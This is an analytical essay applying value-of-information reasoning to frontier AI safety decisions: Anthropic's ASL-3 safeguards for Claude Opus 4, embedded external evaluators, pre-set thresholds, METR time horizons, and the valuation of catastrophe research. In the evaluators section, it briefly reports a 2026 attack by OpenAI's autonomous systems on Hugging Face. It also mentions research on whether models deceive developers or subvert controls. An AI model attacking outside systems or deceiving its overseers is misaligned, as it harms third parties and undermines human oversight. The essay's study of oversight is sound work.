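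The price of health losses came from EPA's long-standing practice, which has since changed. In a recent air pollution rule, the agency estimated the costs to industry but not the value of the health benefits, according to Issues in Science and Technology (2026). An accepted price therefore depends on an institution being willing to keep using it. No institution has established a price for an AI catastrophe, and research on asteroids and nuclear war has the same gap. The range of plausible prices for an AI catastrophe is probably much wider than EPA's $1,000 to $110,000, which was already wide enough to change the cost-weighing regulator's best choice from the fast test to no test.

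EPA faces the same decision for thousands of chemicals, although it aims to complete only three to five of the fast assessments a year. AI developers also make release decisions repeatedly. But a chemical stays the same after the test, so EPA could count the benefits of a result over 20 years, while a result for one AI model may not hold for the next.

Frontier AI meets the National Academy's criteria of high stakes and risk from delay, but often not its criteria of clear decision rules and quantified inputs. A developer could supply a decision rule by stating an action threshold, much as the target-risk regulator does, and then compare fast and slow tests without putting a price on catastrophe. The developer would still need a prior and an estimate of how often each test is wrong.

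## Claude Opus 4: strong safeguards before the evidence was settled

A developer without these figures still has to choose which protections to release a model with. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4.

### What Anthropic decided

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds for its models. When a model crosses one, Anthropic must move it to a higher AI Safety Level (ASL), which requires stronger protections. A model crosses the threshold that mattered for Opus 4 if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

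According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below this threshold for release under the baseline level, ASL-2. Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tests, which measure weapons-related skills without anyone building a weapon. It was stronger on tasks about acquiring viruses, and experts who tried to get dangerous help from it saw more worrying behavior. Some outside testers said it was different in kind from any model they had tested before.

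Anthropic also ran an uplift trial. In such a trial, one group plans a biological task with the model's help, another group has only the internet, and graders compare the plans. This measures how much the model helps. To estimate the probability of an attack, an analyst would also need to know how many people might try and how often a better plan would lead to a working weapon.

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. It could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, so it activated them as a precaution and continued its evaluation. Anthropic says that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine the model's status. At the same time, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 because that model's results were not close to the threshold.

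The ASL-3 protections are designed to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. To prevent misuse, separate language models called classifiers monitor users' requests and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. They need a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes block legitimate requests. To prevent theft, Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls.

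It is not entirely clear whether Anthropic had to apply ASL-3. Its announcement says that its policy requires the higher level if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. On that wording, uncertainty was enough to make ASL-3 compulsory. But Anthropic also describes the step as one the policy allows if the company wants to err on the side of caution.

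Anthropic had largely decided on the stronger protections before it had the test results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided that its next most advanced model would get them even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. The tests of Opus 4 were therefore unlikely to change the level of protection at release, so their VOI for that choice was low. They were more useful for other decisions, because Anthropic still had to rule out a need for the even stricter ASL-4 and decide whether Sonnet 4 could go without ASL-3. It also said that it might remove the protections from Opus 4 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

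### Safeguards first or evidence first

The decision can be interpreted as a choice about what to do while a test is still running. The numbers below come from the invented safeguards example, not from Anthropic.

As before, strong safeguards cost 1 unit, a dangerous model with standard safeguards causes a loss of 20, and the test takes a quarter of the release period. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 7%. Once the result is in, the developer follows it, and the expected loss for a full period would be 0.749. With strong safeguards during the test, the total is:

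0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.749 = 0.81

With standard safeguards during the test, it is:

0.25 × 1.4 + 0.75 × 0.749 = 0.91

At a prior of 3%, the order reverses.

| Prior | Strong safeguards during the test | Standard safeguards during the test | Strong throughout, no test | Standard throughout, no test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 7% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

The second half of each sum is the same whichever safeguards the developer uses while waiting. The difference comes entirely from the waiting time:

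difference = t × (p × L − C)

Here t is the fraction of the period that the test takes, p the prior, L the loss and C the cost of strong safeguards. The formula does not include the quality of the test. A developer choosing the interim safeguards needs to know only whether the prior is above the action threshold, C/L, which is 5% in this example. A slow test makes a wrong choice worse because t is larger. Anthropic's remark about models near a threshold suggests that tests are slowest when the choice is hardest.

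This result depends on being able to remove the safeguards. If the developer had to keep them for the whole period, using them first would cost 1 unit at a 7% prior, compared with 0.91 for waiting without them. The test comes back negative about 91% of the time at this prior, so if removing the safeguards costs more than about 0.11 units, starting with them has no advantage. Anthropic's classifiers look easy to remove because they are separate from the model. The security controls may be harder to remove because they change how staff work.

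The harm may also be irreversible. If somebody steals a model's weights during the test, switching on protections afterwards does not recover the weights. The calculation above assumes harm builds up evenly and stops when the developer acts, so it understates the case for protecting the weights first.

The loss from an unnecessary precaution also matters. If strong safeguards imposed a loss of 2 units instead of 1, the action threshold would rise to 10%. At a 7% prior, the developer would then do better to wait with standard safeguards. The expected loss would be 0.98, compared with 1.13 under strong safeguards. The narrow scope of Anthropic's classifiers is therefore important. A filter that blocked most biology questions would burden many more legitimate users, although Anthropic can exempt customers it has vetted.

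The example leaves out a further benefit. Anthropic wanted to use the protections early so that it could improve them before it really needed them. Running the classifiers on real traffic shows how often they block harmless requests, and paying outsiders to find ways around them shows where they fail. So the precaution also produced information, which would be useful for later models even if Opus 4 turned out to be safe.

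None of this proves that Anthropic chose correctly, because someone who wanted to defend the decision could pick a probability of 7% and someone who thought it wasteful could pick 3%. But the 20 to 1 ratio is probably far too low for a weapon that could kill many people. If the loss were 1,000 times the cost of the safeguards, the action threshold would be 0.1%, and both would start with strong safeguards.

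### How long evaluators have

Anthropic had to decide on safeguards for Opus 4 before it had finished its own evaluation. Outside evaluators have usually had even less time. Until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, considers this too late for some of the worst risks because companies use their models internally long before releasing them. Its example is a 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

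If that is right, these risks should be assessed before the company starts using a model internally, rather than just before release. The company may already have made that decision by the time outside evaluators arrive.

More recent exercises have looked inside companies, but for a limited time. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16.

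Publication takes longer. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which set out its case that the risks from its models are acceptable, and METR reviews parts of them. METR (2026) published its review of one section of the February 2026 report on May 8. Its review of the August report, which covered models as of July 15, came out on November 5, just over 16 weeks later. Anthropic could learn of METR's concerns before then, but a customer or regulator who relied on the published review would have had no independent opinion for most of that time.

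### Does embedding evaluators lengthen the window?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and have them help assess training as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

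OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four organizations, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four are Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyzes what happens inside models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their respective agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects the terms of all four.

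| Evaluator | Company | Time and staff | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Ongoing, six people | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four months, six people | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

These evaluators can start earlier than those who saw only the final version. For example, METR is to examine versions of a model from different stages of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). A test finished by the time of release has no delay penalty. In the safeguards example with a 7% prior, an immediate result is worth 0.251 units. A result that arrives a quarter of the way through the period is worth 0.188 units to a developer that uses strong safeguards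 in the meantime, and 0.088 to one that doesn't. Early testing is therefore most valuable to developers that would otherwise wait for the result without strong safeguards.

The comparison assumes that a test on an unfinished model is as good as one on the finished model. More training may change the model, so part of the early result may no longer apply at release. In this example, an early test is still the better choice for the careful developer if it keeps at least three-quarters of its value.

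However, more time for testing lengthens the decision window only if someone is prepared to change course because of what the evaluators find. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The last objection is the most serious for VOI, because finding a problem three months before release has no value for the release decision if the company would release the model unchanged anyway.

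The new arrangements may still be useful. Companies do act on evidence when they are not obliged to, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some power over the company, and can also raise disagreements about access with the committee. But none of the published terms described here gives an evaluator the right to delay a release.

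Access is also narrower at OpenAI than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access, though Transluce can report what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more of its staff.

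Such limits matter for VOI if they hide facts that would change a decision. Von Arx argues that evaluators learn what they have missed by talking with employees. A six-week study that finds an unexpected gap in OpenAI's tests could be worth more than a longer one that repeats those tests, and evaluators who cannot talk freely to staff are less likely to find such a gap.

People outside the companies see less of the evidence. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although internal use is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but a government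 making its own decision would have to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

Embedded evaluators probably give the developer useful evidence earlier. Regulators and the public have gained much less so far, and how much they gain depends on how quickly the evaluators can publish and how much they have to leave out.

### Fixing the response in advance

Evidence is more likely to affect a decision if a company writes down beforehand which result leads to which action. Anthropic's capability thresholds are rules of this kind, and other leading developers have published similar ones. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the day Anthropic released Opus 4, summarizes how such rules work. The company tests a model for dangerous capabilities, the results determine its risk level, and if the risk is too high, the company commits to hold the model back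 until it has put protections in place. These commitments were voluntary in the US at the time.

Such a rule lets the company do the difficult thinking about values and probabilities once, when it writes the rule, rather than for each model in the last weeks before release. The people applying the rule need only the test result.

People can also agree on a rule without agreeing on the prior. In the safeguards example, using strong safeguards after a positive result and standard ones after a negative result is the best response to the test for any prior probability of danger between about 0.5% and 9.5%. Advisers who put that probability at 1%, 3% and 7% could all agree to this rule. But only the third would want strong safeguards before the result arrives, so a complete rule also has to cover the waiting period.

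The rule also has to cover unclear results. If a test result doesn't change the probability of danger, the adviser at 7% would want strong safeguards and the adviser at 3% would not. The disagreement that the rule was meant to avoid would then return, with less time to settle it. Choosing strong safeguards when the adviser at 3% is right would be 0.40 units worse over a full period than choosing standard ones, and the opposite mistake would be equally bad if the adviser at 7% is right. But with a loss of 200 units instead of 20, both advisers would want strong safeguards after an unclear result, and omitting them would be 5 units worse even at a 3% prior.

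Anthropic's ASL-3 rule settled this question in favor of protection. If the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, it had to act as if the model had crossed it. The rule also gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests, because only a clear negative result would free it from the safeguards. Under the opposite default, the developer would gain from leaving it unclear whether the model had crossed the threshold. The rule's weakness is that the word "sufficiently" lets the company decide how far below the threshold is enough.

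METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's July models might have crossed its early warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate AI research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

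*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic said in public and in private. In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

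The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much too small to matter for the level of risk, but it may determine whether the company has to act if a rule uses 2 as its threshold. The uncertainty in the estimate was clearly larger than 0.03, so more precise arithmetic would not have helped. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. In that situation, a pre-set rule no longer saves analysis, because people have to argue about whether its condition has been met. The company that would bear the burden of acting also makes that decision.

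A more basic problem is that crossing the threshold gives little indication of how much precaution is justified. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, even though METR thought the threshold might have been crossed. These views are consistent because the threshold is an early warning, meant to prompt action before the danger is serious. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to work out beforehand how much precaution is justified, and if they choose a poor threshold, people may apply it for years without redoing the calculation.

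### Splitting the release decision into stages

Another response to having little time to decide is to make a smaller decision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that pressure on developers to release systems quickly reduces scrutiny, and that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent although nobody involved understands them. They propose requiring decision-makers to show that they understand the system, the argument for its safety and the decision itself.

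The test case was an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wants to use an AI coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. A team of four spent 12 weeks playing the roles of safety experts and decision-makers. They started by asking whether to deploy the agent, and concluded they could not make an adequate safety case for it as first proposed.

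So they changed the decision to whether, at what engineers call a gate review, to invest in more controls and evidence so that the company could decide about deployment later. They also narrowed the agent's use to product development and added ways to detect and contain harmful code. The original decision needed evidence that the agent was safe, which nobody had, while the new one needed only a good reason to believe that further work could produce that evidence.

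The gate review suits VOI because gathering more information is one of the options. Doing so would be worthwhile if the expected improvement in the later decision exceeded the cost of the extra work and of waiting. Barrett and colleagues did not make this calculation. They acknowledge that the choice would require comparing the cost of the controls and the evidence with the productivity gained from the agent, minus any disruption from false alarms, and that they did not make that comparison. The staged approach makes the right question easier to see, but someone still has to estimate these quantities or at least set a threshold.

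One part of their method needs no numbers. The decision-maker lists everything they do not understand and answers, for each item, whether the decision depends on it. They can leave a gap alone if the decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, they must resolve it, explain why they trust somebody else's understanding, or put off the decision. This is close to the first step of a VOI analysis, which is to discard any uncertainty that could not change the choice. It takes far less time than a simulation, but it cannot show which of the remaining gaps is most worth closing.

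The evidence for the method is limited. RobotCorp is fictional, the team gathered no real evidence about the new controls, and nobody tested whether the proposed checks reveal what a decision-maker understands. RobotCorp is also a customer, not a developer of frontier models, so it can put off using a coding agent and continue with human programmers. A developer that delays a release may fall behind its competitors.

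A developer can still split its own decision into stages by releasing a model to a few users first. In the safeguards example with a 7% prior, suppose only a tenth of users have access during the test, with standard safeguards. If harm is proportional to the number of users, the expected loss during the test is 0.035 units, compared with 0.25 for a full release with strong safeguards. The limited release is better if the business lost in that time is worth less than 0.215 units. For biological weapons, however, one malicious user may be enough to cause the harm, so who the first users are matters more than how many there are.

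Each stage also needs evidence that applies to the model then in use. The RobotCorp team limited its safety claim to three months and one version of the agent. If the company moved to a newer Gemini model, it would have to repeat the validation before the agent could add code to its products again.

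## ARC-AGI and METR's time horizon: how long a test result stays useful

A company has to repeat its validation more often when models change quickly. Scores on ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests that people find fairly easy, have gone out of date within months.

ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% in May 2025 (Chollet et al., *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver in unfamiliar interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for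 OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one.

The two November scores on ARC-AGI-3 are for the same model, so a score depends on the setup as well as the model. A better setup can make an old score misleading even without retraining. ARC-AGI does not measure danger, but a developer that used a similarly low score to rule out a dangerous ability might have to test again within months.

### METR's time horizon

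METR measures AI capability on a scale with no fixed maximum: the length of the tasks that a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals first attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the curve that METR originally fitted to the results:

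log[ p / (1 − p) ] = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the AI completes a task that takes a person time t. A higher α means a more capable AI, and β describes how fast p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β). It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them.

GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's is about 5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. By then the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks. In May 2026, about 14 months after it first published the measure, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with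 its current tasks.

In November, METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

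The speed of growth depends on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A doubling time makes it possible to give a reassuring score an expiry date:

time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

Suppose a developer decides it will need strong safeguards once a model's horizon reaches 40 hours (an invented threshold), and its best model is now at 5 hours. The gap is a factor of eight, or three doublings.

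| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 588 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 393 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 267 days |

The score would stay useful for nine months on the fastest trend and 19 months on the slowest. A cautious developer would plan for the shorter period, and Cotra's experience supports this. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it exceeding 40 hours. By March 5 she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

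### Counting the decisions a result informs

For health economists, "time horizon" means the number of years over which a study's result will inform decisions, or its useful life. The study's total value over those years is:

total value = v × Σ nₖ / (1 + r)ᵏ

Here v is the value per decision, nₖ the number of decisions in year k, and r the discount rate.

Medical results can stay useful for a long time. *Historical lifetimes of drugs in England* (2010) estimated how long drugs stay in use and found that, under certain assumptions, the total VOI is 21 times the VOI for a single year. A result about a single AI model may not stay useful for even one year.

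Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008), in *The Half-Life of Truth*, say analysts often choose the number of years arbitrarily. The number stands in for future changes in technologies, prices and information, and they recommend modeling those changes directly instead of choosing a number. In their simplified example of this approach, the VOI for the whole decision could rise or fall over time, but the VOI of the quantities that current research can measure tended to fall.

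This distinction is useful for AI because it may become more important every year to know whether frontier models can help someone build a weapon, while last year's test scores become less useful for finding out.

New information can also make a result outdated before the model changes. On November 9, 2026, METR (2026) published observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had made on September 23. It referred readers to a newer assessment, published on November 5 and based on much more internal information.

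In the safeguards example, the test is worth 0.249 units per release at a 3% prior. If it costs 1 unit and the result applies to four similar releases, its total value is 0.996 units, slightly less than its cost. With five releases, the total is 1.245 units, which is more than the cost.

The result may not hold for all five. Suppose each new release has a 20% chance of being so different that the result no longer applies to it or to any later model, and that the developer can tell when this happens. The expected value is then:

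0.249 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …)

The test now needs eight releases instead of five to pay for itself. If the chance of a break is more than about 25% per release, the test never pays for itself.

The developer may also fail to notice that a result is out of date. At a 7% prior, the developer would use strong safeguards without a test, and a fresh test result is worth 0.251 units. If the developer instead relies on an old result that has no bearing on a new model with the same 7% chance of being dangerous, that result is negative about 91% of the time, and the developer then wrongly switches to standard safeguards. This raises the expected loss from 1 to about 1.37, an increase larger than the benefit of a fresh result. At a 3% prior, the harm is only about 0.03 units, because the developer would have used standard safeguards anyway. Expiry dates therefore matter most when a test result is the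 reason for removing a precaution.

### Does fast change always lower VOI?

Fast change shortens the life of a result, but it can also raise VOI.

Frequent releases create more decisions for a test result to inform, but this adds value only if much of the harm comes from the release itself, as it may when a developer publishes a model's weights. If a result stays valid for a year and is worth 0.249 units per decision, a developer with five releases in that year recovers the test's cost of 1 unit, and a developer with two does not. But if a developer releases five models in the time it used to release one, each model is in use for a fifth as long, and the harm a dangerous model can do and the cost of safeguards may both shrink in proportion. The five decisions together would then be worth 0.249 units, the same as the single decision they replaced.

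Progress can also make danger more plausible. The invented test is worthless at a prior of 0.3%, but if more capable models raise the prior to 3%, the test is worth 0.249 units, and at 5% it is worth 0.45. At 20% it is worthless again. Fast progress could therefore make a test more valuable for several releases before making it worthless. Philips and colleagues describe this kind of rise and fall for the decision as a whole.

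A developer can also reuse a test after its earlier scores stop being useful. Suppose the test costs 0.8 units to build and 0.05 to run, and each run gains 0.199 units after its own cost. The developer then recovers the cost of building the test by the fifth release, even if no score is useful for the next model. The return on building the test therefore depends on how long the test keeps working.

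### How long tests last

A test stops being informative when everyone can predict the result. If every new model tests positive on the invented test for danger, the test's hit rate and false alarm rate are both 100%, so a positive result leaves the prior unchanged.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the same problem for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They write a question's power to tell models apart as:

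d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the capability of the best models. The function φ is highest when θ and c are equal, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, does not distinguish between them. The term z is how predictable the question has become, for example because it appeared in training data. They also argue that new questions become more expensive to write as models improve, because fewer experts can write them. This is an assumption in their model, but METR's experience is consistent with it. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempt each METR task, so timing one 40-hour task this way would take about 160 hours of skilled work. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 set that take people eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

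Some tests stay useful much longer than others, and a test's age is a weak guide to how long it has left. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how far apart the five best models' scores were on 60 text benchmarks, relative to the noise in each test. On 29 of the 60, the scores were so close that the benchmark had largely stopped distinguishing between these models. This was true of 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant.

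Benchmarks with more questions stayed useful longer. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Akhtar and colleagues also named ARC-AGI as a benchmark that had stayed useful despite long exposure. Within months, GPT-6.2 Astra scored close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-2.

A benchmark that no longer separates the best models may still be good enough for a decision about safeguards if a developer only needs to know whether a small, cheap model has an ability that larger models already have. But the developer can no longer use it to rule out abilities in the most capable models.

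### Trends and causes

A trend can stay stable even when the scores behind it are revised. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, but the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. A systematic error in those times could still change an individual model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

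Both checks have limits. METR had not retested the models from before 2023, so the long-run trend could not change much, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold.

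Trends can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of capability began to improve faster around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models. A developer that had relied on the earlier trend would have set the expiry dates for its test results too late.

Knowing why a capability improves may help to predict such breaks. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. If reinforcement learning explains this difference, tests with automatic scoring will go out of date first, including for later models trained in the same way. The explanation would no longer help to predict breaks if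 developers found a new method for training models on open-ended work.

Experiments can establish causes more firmly than trends can. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because assignment was random, the difference probably comes from the models rather than from who used them.

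The 1.8 figure is a causal finding, but only about two models and one task. Two months before it published the pilot, METR had already evaluated a model it judged to be well above Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable 5. The method could stay useful much longer, since METR can give the same task to people using newer models. A finding about what makes a model more helpful to researchers would probably also outlast the 1.8 figure, but METR did not design the pilot to produce one.

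### Whether a score says anything about risk

These estimates of useful life assume that the result was informative about risk in the first place. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, because capability tests measure what a model can do, not the harm it is likely to cause, and there is little guidance on how to use their results in a wider estimate of risk. Another unsolved problem they list is how to keep such tests valid and reproducible as models improve.

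Some of their concerns are about the tests themselves. Evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will, so the test can miss abilities the model already has. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change the result. Others are about the world outside the test, where goals are vaguer and the model interacts with people and other systems.

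Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The extrapolated horizons are not METR's own measurements, and part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. A constant gap would be fairly easy to correct for, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, so a correction would go out of date.

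A test causes false alarms when it overstates models' real-world abilities, and it misses dangerous models when it fails to bring out their abilities. Suppose the invented test detects only 30% of dangerous models instead of 53%, because the models' users have better tools than the evaluators had. At a 3% prior, the test's value falls from 0.249 to 0.12 units per release, so recovering a cost of 1 unit takes nine similar releases instead of five.

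More realistic tests could reduce this problem, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that they are often slow and expensive, especially if they need many qualified participants. If a realistic test detected 90% of dangerous models with the same false alarm rate, it would be worth 0.46 units per release. If it cost 1 unit, its total value would exceed its cost after three releases, provided that the developer had not changed the model too much by then.

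## Asteroids and nuclear war: valuing research without pricing a catastrophe

All of these test values depend on an invented loss, set at 20 times the cost of the safeguards that would prevent it. There is no agreed figure for a real catastrophe. Anthony Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, found that published values for preventing a global catastrophe ranged from $10 billion to infinity, partly because researchers define "global catastrophe" differently. He doubts that the usual value of a statistical life makes sense for harm on this scale. A full dollar estimate would also have to include indirect effects, such as how the public would react and how much damage civilization could take before collapsing.

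Barrett, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, therefore measures research by how much it lowers the cost of reducing risk. If every global catastrophe counts as equally bad, the value of avoiding one multiplies every option's benefit by the same amount. The analyst can leave that value out because it doesn't affect which option reduces risk most per dollar.

### How the formula works

The decision-maker picks the option with the largest expected risk reduction per dollar. Research may reveal a better option. The research is worth paying for until its cost, added to the cost of the better option, brings the reduction per dollar back down to what the old option offered. In simpler notation than Barrett's, this gives:

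value of research = E[ c_before × (r_after / r_before) − c_after ]

Here c is the cost of the best option before or after the research, r is how much that option lowers the annual probability of catastrophe, and E is the average over all the uncertain quantities.

Suppose that before the research, 100 units of money buy a reduction of 0.0001, and after it, 120 units buy a reduction of 0.0002. At the old rate, a reduction of 0.0002 would have cost 200, so the research is worth up to 200 − 120 = 80. If the research cost 80, the decision-maker would pay 200 in total for a reduction of 0.0002, the same rate as before.

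The improvement has to come from switching to a different option. If research showed only that the first option works twice as well as expected, the formula would give a value of 100, but the decision-maker would have bought that option anyway. Barrett allows research to have a positive value when the best option stays the same, whereas an ordinary VOI calculation would give it a value of zero, which is the safer rule.

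The derivation also takes two shortcuts that make Barrett's dollar figures rough. First, it treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. For an option that costs either $50 or $150 with equal probability, the true average risk reduction per dollar is a third higher than this shortcut gives. Second, it assumes that costs and risks are uncorrelated, yet in Barrett's own example the option that reduces risk most is also by far the most expensive.

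### Asteroid tracking against food stockpiles

Barrett's example is a choice between two ways of protecting humanity. One is to track asteroids and deflect any on course for Earth, which costs $250 million a year for 30 years, or $7.5 billion in total. The other is to store a year's food for seven billion people, which costs $1.8 trillion at $0.70 per person per day.

Tracking works only against asteroids bright enough to spot long before impact, not against dark comets, which current systems may not detect until they are approaching. Astronomers have already found about 85% of the large asteroids and ruled out a collision with any of those in the next century. The food would help people survive an asteroid impact, a comet impact or a nuclear war. Barrett assumes that each measure lowers the risks it addresses by between 10% and 90%. He puts the annual probability of a globally catastrophic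 nuclear war at between zero and 0.1%, most likely 0.01%.

He drew 10,000 samples from these ranges, once with nuclear war included and once without.

| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking: cut in annual risk per $1 billion | 4 in 100 million | 4 in 100 million |
| Stockpiles: cut in annual risk per $1 billion | 10 in 100 million | 0.2 in 100 million |
| Better choice on present knowledge | Stockpiles | Tracking |
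| Probability that this choice is really the better one | 80% | 99.9% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

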